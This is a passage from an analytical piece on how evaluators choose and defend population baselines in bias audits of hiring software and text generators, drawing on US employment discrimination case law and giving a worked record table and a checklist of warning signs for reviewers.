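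Eighteen months after Sears won its appeal, the Seventh Circuit was less receptive to an employer's criticism of a statistical comparison. In *Allen v. Seidman*, Judge Posner (1989) considered a promotion test that 39% of Black bank examiners and 84% of white ones had passed, an impact ratio of 0.46. Their employer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, objected that the comparison ignored education and experience. Posner replied that the workers did not have to eliminate every other explanation, and that the employer had taken "pot shots" at the comparison without running its own analysis. The court accepted the finding of disparate impact but sent the case back to determine whether the test was justified.

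The two Seventh Circuit decisions conflict less than they seem to. In each, the appeals court accepted the trial judge's view of the statistics, and the two trial judges had reached opposite views. The pools were also different. Every examiner who took the test had spent at least a year at the same grade and had a recommendation from a regional director, whereas applicants for sales jobs at Sears could differ in many ways. An objection about unmeasured differences is weaker when the people in the pool are already alike.

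The person proposing a baseline also has a duty to justify it. Justice White, in an opinion covering both *Hazelwood* and *Dothard*, suggested that the government should arguably have given some reason to believe that Hazelwood's applicants resembled the area's teachers before the Supreme Court let it use those teachers as a comparison. In *Dothard*, the Court accepted national height and weight figures because nobody had a reason to think that people in Alabama differed in height or weight from the rest of the country. It added that an employer who saw flaws in the data could offer its own evidence.

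A sensible rule for an audit is that the auditor gives a reason for the baseline, and a critic then has to show that the alleged flaw could change the result. The switching value makes this easier to show. Suppose the screener's employer objects that qualified people in group B are less willing to work nights. The baseline would fall from 20% to 18.8% if they were only 7% less likely than other qualified workers to accept the job. That is plausible, so the objection is serious even without new data. For the employer ten times as large, they would have to be about 40% less likely to accept, so that employer should have to produce evidence.

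Courts can't always expect workers to run these calculations, because employers often hold the records. Outside auditors have the same problem with software vendors. Whoever has the data should do the recalculation, and a vendor that refuses to release its data shouldn't benefit from the uncertainty this creates. Posner took that view of the bank examiners' employer, which had thrown away many of the test papers.

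### A written record for each baseline

Zheng and colleagues say their framework supplies "a burden of proof" instead of a universal target. An evaluator can meet that burden with a one-page record. The table shows a completed record for the hiring tool and another for the text generator that made 23 of its 30 invented CEOs female, the fewest among the six models.

| Entry | Hiring tool | Text generator |
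|---|---|---|
| Claim | Group B's share of the shortlist is lower than its share of the qualified workers the employer could have reached | The model makes women a larger share of invented US CEOs than the chosen population would predict |
| Population | Qualified workers in the recruitment area, and employees the company could promote | Residents of the United States |
| Why this population has authority here | The job needs training, and the claim covers recruitment and screening together | The use is present-day fiction for general readers, and the prompt names the country but doesn't ask for a typical CEO |
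| Place and date | Commuting area; outside figures from 2014–2018, staff figures from 2026 | United States; population estimates published in 2024 |
| Source | Census occupation tables (75%) and staff records (25%) | United Nations figures for sex, used as a substitute for gender |
| Level of pooling | One job at one employer, 100 people shortlisted | One model version and one prompt, 30 outputs |
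| Size that matters | Two standard deviations, and a share below 80% of availability | More than five percentage points from the baseline |
| Rivals considered | Availability of 17.75% using commuting figures; 17% using the other census occupation | Current chief executives, 33.0%; equal shares, 50% |
| Switching value | 18.8% | 58.7% |
| What a gap would show | Recruitment and screening together put forward fewer people from group B than expected | The model favours women when it answers this prompt |
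| What a gap would not show | That the software caused it, or that anyone intended it | That the model is unfair, or that it favours women in other jobs or languages |

The evaluator should complete and date every entry above the switching value before seeing any results. The third entry needs the most thought, since a population can be easy to count but irrelevant to the use. If the evaluator can't fill it in, they can describe the output but have no basis for calling it skewed. The record should include the level of pooling because combining jobs can reverse a result (Simpson's paradox).

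The hiring finding is much weaker than the text generator finding. Both rivals to the hiring baseline are below the switching value, so the hiring finding depends on a choice that reasonable auditors could make differently. The text generator's switching value is above all three of its baselines, so even with a tiny sample, the evaluator can report that the model produces too many women without first settling whether CEOs should resemble residents or current chief executives.

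In the earlier example, where 40% of the model's CEOs were women, the evaluator would have to defend the third entry or report both results.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a finished audit can check for several common problems.

- **The auditor chose the baseline after seeing the results.** Suppose group B's true availability is 20%, but the sources would support anything from 18% to 22%. A neutral draw of 100 people would fall at least two standard deviations short of 20% about 2.5% of the time. It would fall that far short of 22% about 4.7% of the time. Picking the highest figure afterwards nearly doubles the risk of a false finding, and picking the lowest can hide a real one. The reviewer should ask for a dated record.
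- **All the rivals point the same way.** An auditor who tests the 20% estimate only against residents and an even split will find that the disparity gets larger each time. Neither comparison tests the estimate, and the 17.75% that could remove the finding is missing.
- **The audit uses a US figure for a worldwide product.** The reviewer should ask where the users are and repeat the comparison for some of those countries. If the verdict changes, or the data doesn't exist, the conclusion should be limited to the United States.
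- **The baseline changed between model versions.** Suppose a company compares its old model, which made 40% of CEOs women, with the workforce figure of 33.0%, a gap of 7 points. It compares its new model, at 44%, with the resident figure of 49.8%, a gap of 5.8. The gap seems to have shrunk, but against the workforce it grew from 7 points to 11. The company should score both models against both baselines.
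- **The audit presents equal shares as neutral.** If one group makes up 10% of a population and another 90%, giving each half the output gives every member of the smaller group nine times the weight of a member of the larger one. An evaluator may have a good reason for that, but has to state it. Zheng and colleagues hold their own rule, equal weight for each person, to the same standard.
- **The baseline has no year or margin of error.** A figure such as "22% of engineers" could be ten years old and several points out. The reviewer should look up both and check whether the possible range includes the switching value.
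- **The audit reports significance without size.** "Statistically significant" means little for a model that produced a million outputs. The reviewer should look for the gap in percentage points and for a tolerance that the auditor set in advance.

Reviewers should apply the *Bazemore* standard to their own objections. For example, a reviewer who thinks the auditor drew the recruitment area too widely should redraw it, recalculate the share and see whether the finding changes.
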